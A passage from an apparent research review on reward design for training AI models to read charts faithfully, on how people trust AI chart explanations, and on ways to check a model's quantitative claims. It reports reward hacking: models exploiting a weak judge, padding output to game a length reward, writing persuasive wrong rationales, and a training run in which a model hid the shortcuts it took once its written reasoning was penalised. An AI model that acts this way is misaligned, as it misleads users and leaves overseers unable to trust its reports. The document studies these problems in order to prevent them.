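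Two features of the experiment make it uncertain whether the same would happen with charts. First, in the paper's examples, the model gives its answer before arguing for it, so the argument cannot help it find the answer. A chart model usually writes its rationale first, so training reinforces whatever kinds of rationale lead to correct answers. Such a rationale may look convincing even when it contains a misreading, because it gives definite values and calculations. Second, if this version of the training also used the shortened passages, the model often lacked the evidence for a good argument, which could explain why its explanations were weak.

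Rewarding correct answers could also make a model's errors harder to catch without making the model more persuasive. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) found that training only for correct answers to grade-school math problems can make the solutions less clear and harder to check. A model explaining its reading of a chart could similarly leave out how it converted a bar's height into a value, so the reader would have nothing to compare with the axis.

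### Adding a judge's preference

Developers of general-purpose chatbots usually want responses that people like as well as correct answers, and they may combine both aims in training. Suppose an attempt earns

$$R = a + \lambda q$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is a human or model judge's rating of the explanation, and $\lambda$ is the weight of that rating.

Now suppose eight attempts at a question about the deceptive home-sales chart all compare the heights of the bars and give the wrong ratio, 2.6. With the answer reward alone, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing. If the judge rates four explanations at 0.8 and four at 0.2, the rewards become $0.8\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$. Their mean is $0.5\lambda$ and their standard deviation $0.3\lambda$, so the advantages are

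$$\frac{0.8\lambda - 0.5\lambda}{0.3\lambda} = +1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2\lambda - 0.5\lambda}{0.3\lambda} = -1$$

Because the weight cancels out, even a very small weight on the judge's rating would train the model to present the misreading in the way the judge prefers. A developer can prevent this by counting the rating only when the answer is correct. But the model would still learn a persuasive style from its correct answers and could use it when it is wrong.

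A judge's preference can also help readers if the judge is good at telling right from wrong. Kirchner and Chen trained small models, called verifiers, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that fooled it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. The effect on people of training a model to convince the verifier therefore depended on whether the model was rewarded for correct or wrong solutions.

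Training a model to produce checkable solutions makes it less accurate than training it only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form while keeping the answers. For charts, the second model would also have to preserve the first model's reading of the chart. Otherwise, it could replace a misreading with a clear but invented explanation.

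### People who rely on AI explanations and charts

A model's explanations can increase people's trust in its wrong answers even when the model has had no further training. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were correct. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted 64.5% of the answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong. Those who saw a summary accepted 58.5%, and 43.6% of those were wrong. In both groups, about a quarter of all answers were wrong but accepted. Accepted answers were least often wrong when people saw arguments both for and against them.

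People may also respond to how an explanation sounds. If so, the overconfidence that RLVR can produce would matter. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that explanations often make an AI system seem more reliable even when they are wrong, and that people with favourable attitudes towards AI are more likely to rely on it too much.

No known controlled experiment measures how often people accept a model's wrong reading of a chart. The nearest study is *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers watched 20 people without training in data visualization use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts. Each person completed three tasks with data about either films or cars, such as showing an investor which film genres perform best, and then wrote down three to five conclusions per task.

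ChatGPT produced 178 charts, which averaged 1.89 design flaws each. Fifty had truncated axes, and 42 were hard or impossible to use. ChatGPT did not identify any of those 42 as a problem. The researchers also found that ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 charts. Some of its claims had no support in the chart, although a few could have been true of the data. In other cases, it described colour coding that did not exist or wrongly explained the symbols in a box plot.

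Participants still rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.93. Many said they trusted ChatGPT because it followed their instructions or because its charts looked clear. Several voiced doubts, but the researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions. ChatGPT gave two participants line charts of film budgets and earnings that showed opposite trends, because it averaged each year's values in one chart and summed them in the other.

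These results suggest that people would often miss a misread value, but they do not show that ChatGPT's misreadings convinced anyone. Participants wrote down 11 factually incorrect conclusions, roughly 4–6% of the total, and copied none of them from ChatGPT. Ten came from charts with design problems, so most of the recorded errors arose when people read badly drawn charts for themselves. The study had no comparison group working without AI.

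When Lee and colleagues gave the same opening requests to Gemini and Claude, both drew charts with fewer flaws. But Claude made other errors, in one case describing a "strong downward slope" in an empty chart. A user would notice that immediately, but could easily miss a wrong value in a crowded chart.

In a controlled experiment, researchers could show people a chart and a model's correct or incorrect reading of it, with or without the model's rationale, and then ask what they believe about the data. Comparing responses to the same model's outputs before and after training on chart answers would show whether the training changed the acceptance rate $f$. People who saw only the chart would provide a baseline, since a deceptive chart can mislead them on its own.

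### Can models predict what will mislead people?

A model that can identify which charts mislead people could warn them. Bharti, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this ability in *CHARTOM* by asking models what fraction of typical university students each chart would mislead. To measure the actual fraction, they had 68 students answer a factual question about each chart and recorded the share who got it wrong.

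For line charts, the error rate was 3% when the axis was normal and 83% when it was upside down. But errors can have causes other than deception. On one group of honest bar charts, 76% of students answered wrongly, compared with 69% on the manipulated versions. Those questions were apparently hard in both versions, so the increase in errors from the honest chart to the deceptive one measures deception better than the error rate on the deceptive chart alone.

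Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best predictions of the ten models, with an average error of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.60 with the true values. The others had average errors between 0.29 and 0.46 and correlations of at most 0.31. Based on the averages Bharti and colleagues report for each chart design, answering 0.5 every time would give an error of roughly 0.3, so most models did little or no better than a constant guess. They tended to underestimate how many people the most deceptive designs would mislead and overestimate how many the harmless ones would.

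The designs that misled people most also tended to mislead the models most, with a rank correlation of 0.60. A model that is misled by an upside-down axis will probably not warn the reader about it.

Newer models are not necessarily good at giving warnings either. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 2,336 COVID-19 posts with charts and decide whether each was misleading. Other researchers had labelled half of the posts as misleading. GPT-5.4 did best on both main versions of the test. It flagged 86% of the misleading posts, but only 56% of the posts it flagged were misleading. Since there were equal numbers of both kinds, it also flagged about 67% of the other posts. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of all posts. The models gave very similar explanations for flagging sound posts and misleading ones.

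Blasilli and Angelini describe this as spontaneous detection, but the prompt told the models that the chart might be misleading and contain distortions, which probably encouraged false alarms. The labels also record errors in the posts, not what readers came to believe. The study therefore tests whether models recognize misleading material, while *CHARTOM* comes closer to testing whether they can predict its effect on people.

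The models also had trouble explaining how a post misled. Eleven visualization experts mostly attributed design errors to the way the chart represented data, and reasoning errors to the choice of data or the wording. Many models pointed to the choice of data regardless of the error. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick followed the experts' pattern most clearly, but only after the researchers told them which errors each post contained.

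Better predictions of how people misread charts could be used to warn readers or to deceive them. A model that predicts most readers will misread an upside-down axis could point out the axis or redraw the chart. The same prediction could help someone choose the design most likely to make a fall in sales look like a rise. The reward used in training affects which use is encouraged. A reward for correct answers does not directly favour either, because it does not depend on what any reader believes. A reward for a judge's approval can favour deception when the judge cannot check the model's reading of the chart. This can happen even if the model does not predict what misleads people, because reinforcement learning can find convincing errors by trial and error.

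## Training rewards that check the reading as well as the answer

A reward based only on the final answer gives full credit when a model misreads a chart but happens to answer correctly, and none when it reads the chart faithfully but makes an arithmetic error. Several teams have therefore added rewards for what a model writes about an image before it answers. The most developed of these methods for charts improved accuracy on unfamiliar charts, but there is mixed evidence on whether it made the written readings more accurate.

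### How a reading reward changes an update

In the earlier example, three of six faithful readings ended in an arithmetic slip, and two invented readings led to the right answer by chance. The answer reward gave faithful readings an average advantage of −0.26 and invented ones +0.77. A program could also compare the stated values with the chart's data and add 1 point if they match.

| Attempts | Answer | Reading | Total reward | Advantage |
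|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 faithful, correct answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.29 |
| 3 faithful, arithmetic slip | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.77 |
| 2 invented, correct answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.77 |

The average advantage is now +0.26 for a faithful reading and −0.77 for an invented one, the exact reverse of before. Training still discourages the arithmetic slips, as it should. The hard part is checking the reading reliably for thousands of training charts.

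### The rewards in Chart-RVR

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a reward that checks the reading as well as the answer. Their September 2026 version, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, adds a comparison with answer-level GRPO and new measures of the rationale.

The model first names the chart type, then writes out the chart's data as a table, then reasons in numbered steps, and finally gives its answer. Each part earns its own reward:

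| What the reward checks | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| The answer matches the stored one, within 5% for numbers | 1 |
| The response has all the required parts | 1 |
| The response is 150 to 400 tokens long | 1 |
| The chart type is correct | 1 |
| The table has the right column headings and cell values | 2, plus 0.5 if a program can parse it |
| The reasoning steps resemble those of a reference rationale | 2 |

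The answer therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the maximum reward. An attempt with a perfect table and a wrong answer can outscore one with the right answer and a poor table, which is impossible when the reward checks only the answer.

The table reward adds the share of correct headings to the share of correct cells. A table for the home-sales chart would have two years and two sales figures, making four cells. A model that writes 16,803 for 2016 instead of 16,303 gets three of the four right and loses 0.25 points. If the question asks which year had more sales, the answer reward would not penalize this error.

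The resulting signal is weak, though, because Sinha and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the rewards only when it is larger than 1. Ordinary GRPO always divides by it, which magnifies small differences. If two of four attempts make this one error and the attempts are otherwise equal, the advantages are +0.125 and −0.125, whereas ordinary GRPO would give +1 and −1.

Cells also have to match exactly, so a near miss like 16,300 loses as many points as 30,000. That is reasonable when the chart prints its values, but not when the model has to estimate them from an axis, because a good estimate then usually earns the same as a wild guess.

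A more serious limitation is that the researchers had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write the reference tables, along with the chart types and rationales, after seeing each question and its answer. Three researchers checked a sample of 1,000 rationales, and each rejected fewer than six. The table reward therefore measures agreement with the larger model's reading, which is usually but not always correct. The 6,000 training questions come in equal parts from ChartQA, PlotQA and ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no questions. PlotQA's charts are synthetic, so for those at least, the true data must have existed when someone drew them.

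### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar charts

Sinha and colleagues compared rewards by reimplementing the answer-level training of BIGCHARTS-R1 on their own model and data. The table shows accuracy in percent. Some training questions came from ChartQA and PlotQA, while the other three collections were new to the model.

| Training | ChartQA | PlotQA | EvoChart | ChartQAPro | ChartBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
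| None, answering directly | 82.0 | 80.5 | 48.7 | 25.7 | 66.0 |
| None, writing a table and steps first | 73.1 | 52.7 | 29.6 | 15.8 | 51.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 23.6 | 64.6 |
| Supervised, then answer-level GRPO | 84.2 | 77.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 | 66.3 |
| GRPO: answer, format and length | 76.7 | 56.2 | 38.9 | 17.6 | 48.1 |
| The same, plus chart type and table | 81.8 | 76.2 | 51.7 | 27.7 | 65.3 |
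| Full Chart-RVR | 84.6 | 78.7 | 53.4 | 28.4 | 68.3 |

On ChartQA, Chart-RVR beat answer-level GRPO by 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.7 points that Sinha and colleagues found when they repeated Chart-RVR's training on three random samples of questions. On EvoChart, a collection of irregular real-world charts, the lead was 8.2 points, far more than such variation would explain. Researchers who test only on a benchmark like ChartQA could therefore miss most of the benefit.

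However, some of the EvoChart gap may come from the models each run started with. The answer-level run started from the supervised model, which already scored 2.6 points lower on EvoChart than the original model. Chart-RVR appears to have started from the original model.

The last three rows are a cleaner comparison because those runs seem to share a starting point. On EvoChart, the rewards for chart type and table added 12.8 points, and the similarity reward added another 1.7. But the run without these rewards is a weak baseline. It scored 76.7% on ChartQA, while Xu and colleagues raised the same model to 85.3% with rewards for the answer and format. One likely reason is that this run had to write a data table but got no feedback on its contents, and the untrained model also did much worse when it had to write a table first. A fairer baseline would have received the answer reward and been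 free to reason without a table.

Results on CharXiv's reasoning questions also suggest a more modest advantage. A version of Chart-RVR trained on 30,000 harder questions scored 34.3%. Models of the same size trained with answer rewards scored 34.9% in ChartM3 and 37.4% in BIGCHARTS-R1, although they were trained on different data.

### Whether the stated values became more accurate

Higher accuracy does not show that the model reads more faithfully. Sinha and colleagues measured faithfulness with two scores, and lower is better for both. The invented-value rate is the share of numbers in the first three reasoning steps that are not within 5% of any value in the reference table. The table error adds the share of missing headings to the share of wrong cells, so it runs from 0 to 2.

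| Test set | Invented values: prompted / supervised / Chart-RVR | Table error: prompted / supervised / Chart-RVR |
|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 15% / 11% / 10% | 0.46 / 0.38 / 0.49 |
| PlotQA | 12% / 8% / 8% | 0.65 / 1.13 / 1.03 |
| ChartFC | 18% / 14% / 13% | 0.65 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| EvoChart | 31% / 26% / 18% | 0.99 / 1.28 / 1.22 |
| ChartQAPro | 46% / 41% / 34% | 0.72 / 1.05 / 1.03 |

"Prompted" means the original model, which researchers asked to write a table and steps without training it. On EvoChart, the invented-value rate fell from 26% after supervised training to 18% with Chart-RVR. This is the best evidence that rewarding the reading makes the rationale more accurate. However, the paper gives no rate for answer-level GRPO, so it does not show whether an answer reward would have reduced invented values as much.

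The rate also misses values that the model attaches to the wrong item. If a rationale gives 15,509 as the sales for 2016 when the table lists it for 2015, the number still counts as supported because it appears in the table. EvoChart and ChartQAPro don't have true data tables. Their reference tables came from the same 72-billion-parameter model that wrote the training tables, so Chart-RVR may match them partly because it learned to imitate that model. A human annotator agreed closely with the larger model on 200 of these charts, which reduces this concern.

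The table errors are harder to reconcile with the method's aim. Chart-RVR's tables were no closer to the reference than the prompted model's on ChartQA, and much further from it on PlotQA. The prompted model's tables were also closer on EvoChart and ChartQAPro. Sinha and colleagues point to an improvement of 0.06 over supervised training on EvoChart, but both Chart-RVR and the supervised model had larger errors there than the prompted model.

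It is odd for a model to get worse at something its training rewarded, but part of the explanation may be that exact matching counts a differently worded heading or a slightly inaccurate estimate as an error. The invented-value rate allows a 5% error and ignores headings, so it can improve while the table error gets worse. Even so, the results don't show that Chart-RVR generally reconstructs the data behind a chart more faithfully.

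### Rewarding similarity to a reference rationale

For the similarity reward, a small language model turns each reasoning step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program then compares the first three steps with the matching steps of the reference, and the rest of the reasoning as a whole. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of numbers, the similarity is

$$s = \frac{1 + \cos\theta}{2}$$

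Two unrelated sentences, with a cosine of 0, still score 0.5. The sentences "The 2016 bar reaches 16,303" and "The 2016 bar reaches 16,803" differ in one digit and would probably score close to 1, although one is false. The reward is therefore much better at checking that a rationale follows the expected steps than at checking the values in them.

The first version of the paper says this reward encourages reasoning to "stylistically follow an algorithmic skeleton". The new version uses the same formula but says it rewards the procedure rather than the surface form.

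The results fit the earlier description better. Sinha and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how checkable the rationales were, and adding the similarity reward raised the average rating from 3.58 to 4.36 out of 5. Accuracy on EvoChart rose by only 1.7 points. Under the rating instructions, rationales score higher if they use separate steps with stated quantities, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The reference rationales have this form, so a model that imitates them will score well. Separate steps help a reader find errors without making them less likely.

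In one of the paper's failure cases, Chart-RVR had to give G7 inflation in 2023, and the correct answer was 5. It read the value as 6, then wrote that it had verified the figure of 6.0%. The researchers criticise the supervised model for confirming wrong values in the same way, without reading the chart again. The prompt for the reference rationales specified a final verification step, so the similarity reward favours text that describes a check, whether or not the model performs one.

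Readers may find such a rationale convincing. In a small study, five volunteers with graduate-level training compared rationales for five questions, and most preferred Chart-RVR's on four. But all the rationales led to correct answers, so the study did not test whether people would trust Chart-RVR more when it was wrong.

### Rewards for describing the image correctly

Most images do not come with a data table, so other teams have used a second model to check the trained model's description of an image. Their methods mainly target geometry and photographs but could also apply to charts.

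*Perception-R1* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether an answer reward improves perception. It compared an answer-trained model with its starting version on 50 problems and found no significant difference in how well they perceived the images (p = 0.69), although a sample this small could easily miss a real improvement.

They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve 1,442 geometry problems and extracted visual facts, such as the length of a side, from its correct solutions. During training, a language model judged what share of these facts appeared in each response, and that share became part of the reward. Perception now improved significantly on the same 50 problems (p = 0.04). Accuracy on MathVerse was 54.3%, compared with 53.0% for the same training without the perception reward.

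The results depend heavily on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the reward rose quickly, but the model scored lower than before training on two tests, MathVerse (46.1%, down from 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2%, down from 25.1%). Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit the weak judge. Even with a better judge, the reward would not penalize false statements, because it only counts the true facts in a response. If the reference list contained only the two home-sales figures, a rationale that gave both correctly but wrongly added that the axis starts at 0 would get full marks.

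PERCEVAL, a checking model from Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, addresses false statements directly. It compares each claim in a rationale with the image and marks the words that are wrong. Those words then receive a lower advantage than the rest of the attempt. If $A$ is the attempt's advantage, a marked word gets

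$$A - 0.1\,|A|$$

This correction is small. If a correct attempt has an advantage of +0.77, a false claim about the axis in it would still get +0.69, so training would reinforce the claim at 90% of full strength. A stronger penalty of 0.3 gave worse results. Min and colleagues attribute this to the penalty also falling on harmless words in the marked passages.

On ChartQA, the method raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 83.3% with ordinary GRPO to 86.5%, though a later comparison in the same paper gives 85.0% for what appears to be the same setting. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. Most of the training data involved finding small objects in large photographs, so it would not necessarily produce a consistent gain on charts.

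Min and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was learning to deceive the checker, PERCEVAL. The share of responses that PERCEVAL marked as containing errors fell and then levelled off. They take this as evidence of real improvement, arguing that a model learning to deceive PERCEVAL would have kept lowering the share. But the share could also level off if the model learned a few ways to avoid detection and then found no more. Because PERCEVAL supplied both the penalty and the measurement, only an independent check could tell these cases apart.

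### ChartCynics and the penalty for trap answers

The methods so far treat a misreading as an ordinary error. ChartCynics, the system that Zhang and colleagues built to resist misleading charts, instead targets the particular misreading that a chart's design invites. It works in three steps:

1. A program crops the title, legend and axes. A model inspects the crops for misleading features without seeing the question or the answer options, so it has no answer in mind to defend. In the paper's example, it notes that the vertical axis starts at 15,000 and advises reading the tick values instead of comparing heights.
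2. A text-extraction tool turns the chart's printed words and numbers into a table. The system trusts numbers printed on the data marks more than numbers inferred from the axis.
3. A third stage combines the two reports and answers the question. It has to explain why the trap answer is wrong, and it may conclude that the chart does not settle the question.

The researchers first used this procedure without training. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 5,238 worked examples from a larger model that had seen the true data and the trap answers. Finally, they applied GRPO with a reward of +1 for the correct answer and −2 for the trap. The table shows results, in percent, on 305 questions about misleading charts.

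| Stage | Correct | Trap answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45.6 | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| ChartCynics, no training | 60.7 | 24.3 | 15.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.5 | 15.1 | 16.4 |
| After GRPO | 74.4 | 11.1 | 14.4 |

Most of the reduction in trap answers came before the penalty. The procedure and the supervised training together cut them from 122 to 46, and GRPO then cut them to 34. A drop of 12 on 305 questions could partly be chance. The experiment also had no GRPO run with an ordinary answer reward, so it does not show how much the extra penalty contributed.

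The improvement extends beyond the collection that supplied the training questions. On 110 deceptive charts from earlier studies of human readers, the two training stages together raised accuracy from 47.5% to 64.5% and cut the trap rate from 16.2% to 8.2%. Without any training, the procedure also raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, from 68.2% to 86.4% on the same charts.

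The GRPO stage also rewards the model for reading the data correctly, but it only compares the rank order of the numbers in the rationale with that of the true data. A model that read the home-sales bars as 509 and 1,303, their heights above the start of the axis, would earn the full reward because the 2016 value is still the larger. The reward can penalize misreading an inverted axis, which reverses the order, but not misreading a truncated one, which preserves it.

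### When the penalty makes a model too suspicious

A heavy penalty for one kind of error changes which answer it pays to give. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two options, the answer that the chart visually suggests and one alternative. Let $p$ be its probability that the visually suggested answer is correct. Suppose also that other wrong answers earn 0 and that the reward has no other terms. The expected rewards are

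$$\text{suggested answer: } p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2 \qquad \text{alternative: } 1 - p$$

The suggested answer has the higher expected reward only if $3p - 2 > 1 - p$, that is, if $p > 0.75$. Under an ordinary answer reward, the threshold would be 0.5. If a model assigns the suggested answer a probability of 0.7, the expected reward is 0.1 for giving that answer and 0.3 for giving the alternative, so the reward favours the answer to which the model assigns the lower probability. With a penalty of $c$ instead of 2, the threshold is $(1+c)/(2+c)$, so even a penalty of 1 raises it to 0.67.

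Within a GRPO group, the penalty can also reinforce ordinary errors. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, four choose the trap and two make some other mistake. The mean reward is −0.75, so the other mistakes, which earn 0, receive a positive advantage of about +0.58. An ordinary answer reward would discourage them as much as the traps. In the actual results, however, other errors fell slightly during GRPO, perhaps because the reward's other terms offset the effect.

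The training data could further bias a model against the answer a chart visually suggests. All 2,619 training questions are about misleading charts, so that answer is always wrong. A model could learn to avoid the penalty by always rejecting it, without looking at the axis. This habit would produce errors on honest charts, where the taller bar does represent the larger number.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChartCynics does not make models too suspicious. In their test on 122 honest charts, the system answered 94.3% of questions correctly, compared with 88.5% for the chart model ChartMoE. But they tested only the version without training, so the result shows that the procedure does little harm on honest charts but leaves the effect of the penalty untested. Running the trained model on the same 122 charts would be a simple way to test it, and mixing honest charts into the training set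 would probably reduce the risk of making the model too suspicious.

### When training changes what a model admits

A more general objection to rewarding or penalising a rationale is that a model may change what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google observed this by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts openly but took more without mentioning them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

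A similar penalty on charts could target any rationale that mentions comparing bar heights on a truncated axis. The model might then keep comparing the heights but stop mentioning it. Its rationales would look more careful, and anyone who used them to find shortcuts would miss more shortcuts.

Smaller cases of the same problem occurred in the chart and geometry studies. Early in training, the length reward in Chart-RVR led some models to fill space with blank lines or repeat steps, until Sinha and colleagues phased in the reward and gave no credit for filler. The weak judges in Perception-R1 were another example, as was the consistency reward that Zhao and colleagues tried, which taught a model to follow hints instead of looking at the image.

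This objection mostly does not apply to the values a model states when the reward compares them with a true data table. Missing cells lose points and wording does not affect the score, so a model cannot earn the reward by staying silent or sounding careful. Unless it already knows the data, it can dependably earn the full reward only by reading the values correctly. The similarity reward in Chart-RVR lacks this protection because a false step can resemble a true one. A table reward also lacks it when another model wrote the table, because the trained model can earn points by repeating that model's mistakes.

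Even if a model writes an accurate table, it may not use it to answer the question. It could copy 15,509 and 16,303 into its table, then decide which year had more sales by looking for the taller bar. The table and the answer would both be correct, so the model would earn the same reward as if it had used the table. To detect this shortcut, researchers could change a value in the model's table and see whether the answer changes, or have a program calculate the answer from the table. Sinha and colleagues leave to future work experiments that repair errors in the rationale.

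The table reward also checks only what is in the table, so it would not penalise a false statement that the axis starts at 0. When a program draws the training charts, a developer could take each axis's starting value and direction from the program and add both to what the model has to report.

It would also help to make the table part of the answer and to neither reward nor penalize the reasoning before it. The model would then be graded on the values it reports and would have no incentive to hide how it reached them.

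Developers can also encourage faithful reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. In *Be Faithful When Response*, Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected rationales with correct answers and removed one step at a time. They kept a rationale only if at least one removal made the answer wrong and a judge gave it full marks for faithfulness. Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model on 60,000 of these examples raised its ChartQA score from 89.6% to 94.8%, and answer-level reinforcement learning then raised it to 96.6%. Without the examples, the score after reinforcement learning was 89.5%. This approach avoids rewarding the rationale directly, but Gao, Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the rationales stayed faithful after reinforcement learning.

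## How to check a quantitative claim drawn from a chart

Suppose a model reads the deceptive home-sales chart and reports that sales more than doubled. A reader can check this claim without knowing how the model was trained. The table lists seven checks. "Tested" means that researchers have tried the check on models reading charts, and "proposal" means a suggestion based on related findings.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Status |
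|---|---|---|---|
| Score the change, not only the values | Small errors in two values that add up to a wrong change | A correct change described misleadingly | Proposal; tested only on a coarse scale |
| Ask for an interval and allow "cannot be inferred" | False precision and unsupported answers | Confident misreadings, if nobody has the true data | Interval: proposal. Abstaining: tested |
| Answer from an extracted table or a redrawn chart | Misjudged heights and slopes | Errors made during extraction | Tested |
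| State the axis start, direction, scale and units first | An overlooked axis | An axis that the model reads correctly and then ignores | Tested together with other steps |
| Draw the same data honestly and deceptively | Answers that depend on the design | Errors common to both versions | Tested |
| Change the data and keep the design | Remembered answers | A wrong method that still follows the data | Tested |
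| Show the reading to people and ask what they believe | False impressions, even from correct numbers | Where the error arose | Proposal |

### Checking the change itself

The true figures are 15,509 sales in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016, a rise of 794. Suppose the bars had no printed labels and a careful reader could place the top of each one to within 50 sales. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty in the rise is

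$$\sqrt{50^2 + 50^2} \approx 71$$

and the uncertainty in the percentage change is

$$\frac{16{,}303}{15{,}509}\sqrt{\left(\frac{50}{16{,}303}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{50}{15{,}509}\right)^2} \approx 0.005$$

The rise is therefore 794, give or take about 71, or 5.1% plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. Even if both errors were as large as possible and in opposite directions, the rise would still be between 694 and 894.

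"Sales more than doubled" fails this check because sales would have to rise by more than 15,509. "No change" also fails because zero is far outside the range, even though relaxed accuracy would accept a reading of 15,900 for both bars.

The right margin of error depends on the axis range, which a fixed percentage margin doesn't account for. An error of 50 sales is about 3% of the length of an axis from 15,000 to 16,500. On an axis from 0 to 18,000, an error of the same length on the page would be 600 sales, and the uncertainty in the rise would be about 850, which is larger than the rise itself. Someone reading each bar separately from that chart could not rule out "no change", although comparing the tops of neighbouring bars directly would help. The truncated axis exaggerates the ratio between the bars but makes the difference easier to measure.

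In *Chartography*, experts already set a range for each question based on how precisely a person can read the chart. Applying such ranges to differences and rates is still a proposal. Mahbub and colleagues come close in their questions about truncated axes, which ask a model to rate the difference between two bars on a seven-option scale, where a difference of about 15% corresponds to option 3. A scale this coarse can catch a large exaggeration but will miss many smaller ones.

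### Intervals and "cannot be inferred"

A model could also state its own margin of error. Forecasters score such statements with a rule called the interval score, which could be used for charts. If a model gives an interval from $l$ to $u$ that it expects to contain the true value $x$ 90% of the time, its penalty is

$$(u-l) + 20 \times (\text{distance from } x \text{ to the interval})$$

where the distance is zero if $x$ lies inside. For the home-sales chart, where the true rise is 5.1%, the penalties would be:

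| Stated rise | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 4.6% to 5.6% | 1 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 |
| 150% to 160% | about 2,900 |

The rule penalizes vague answers but penalizes confident errors far more. A model gets the lowest average penalty by choosing an interval with a 5% chance that the true value falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above. A user who has only a picture of the chart can't calculate the penalty, because that requires the true data. The user therefore can't tell whether a narrow interval comes from a precise reading or a confident misreading.

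When a chart lacks the data to answer a question, a model may correctly respond "cannot be inferred" only because it misread the chart. Tonglet and colleagues examined a model's answers about 30 misleading charts, which were based on tables extracted from the charts. Depending on the extraction model, 10% to 20% of the answers were correct even though the table was wrong. This typically happened when the correct option was "not enough information" and the faulty table had missing or incorrect values. A stricter check would ask the model to name what is missing, such as "the chart has no figure for 2017".

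### Answering without the original picture

Tonglet and colleagues compared six ways to help models answer questions about misleading charts without further training. Two of them remove the original chart. In table-based question answering, a model copies the chart's data into a table, and a text-only model answers from the table. In redrawing, the text-only model writes code that plots the table as a new chart, which replaces the original. The other four methods keep the original chart and add text to the prompt.

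They tried all six on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, in percent.

| Correction | Misleading charts | Ordinary charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 48.4 |
| Warning that names the flaw | 23.1 | 50.8 |
| Picture and extracted axes | 21.7 | 48.4 |
| Picture and extracted table | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| Picture, table and axes | 28.0 | 47.6 |
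| Table alone | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2 | 46.0 |

Answering from the table alone raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 percentage points across the three models. Redrawing the chart significantly helped two of the three. Adding the table or the axes produced no significant gain when the models could still see the original chart, apparently because they relied on the chart instead.

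On ordinary charts, using the table lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points because the extraction step lost or changed some values, while redrawing the chart caused no significant loss. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B for step-by-step reasoning removed most of the loss from using the table.

Stronger models gain less from redrawing the chart or answering from a table. With GPT-5 mini, redrawing made little difference, and answering from the table lowered accuracy by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on ordinary ones. However, a much weaker text-only model answered from the table, so the drop does not show how well GPT-5 mini would answer from its own table.

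Zhang and colleagues retested both methods in 2026 with Qwen3-VL-8B on 305 questions about misleading charts. The table raised accuracy by 3.6 points and redrawing lowered it by 1.3, differences of 11 and 4 questions that could easily be due to chance. But with the table, the model was deceived less often and made more errors of other kinds. Trap answers fell from 40.0% to 29.5%, while other wrong answers rose from 14.4% to 21.3%. On their 110 charts from studies of human readers, trap answers fell by 11 points and other errors rose by 10.

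Neither method catches an extraction error, because the redrawn chart comes from the same table. Suppose a model ignores where the home-sales axis starts and records the bar heights, 509 and 1,303, as the sales. The table then gives a rise of 156%, and so does a new chart drawn from it with an axis that starts at zero. The new chart follows every design rule, and nothing on it reveals the mistake.

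How often this happens depends on the misleader. Tonglet and colleagues checked the tables that InternVL2.5-8B extracted and found 81% correct for truncated axes, 15% for inverted axes, 8% for three-dimensional effects and none for dual axes. The model also extracted opposite trends from two versions of a CD shipments chart, one with an inverted axis. The values rose from 33 to 90 in one table and fell from 50 to 15 in the other. These methods are therefore least reliable on inverted axes, the design that most consistently misleads models.

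A correct table can still list the years in a confusing order or include only the months that suit the designer's argument.

### Asking about the axis first

Before answering, a model could state where the axis starts, which way it runs, whether its scale is linear, and what units it uses. For the deceptive chart, the correct reply is that the axis starts at 15,000, runs upwards, has a linear scale, and counts homes sold. This should catch a model that never read the axis, but not one that reads it correctly and then ignores it.

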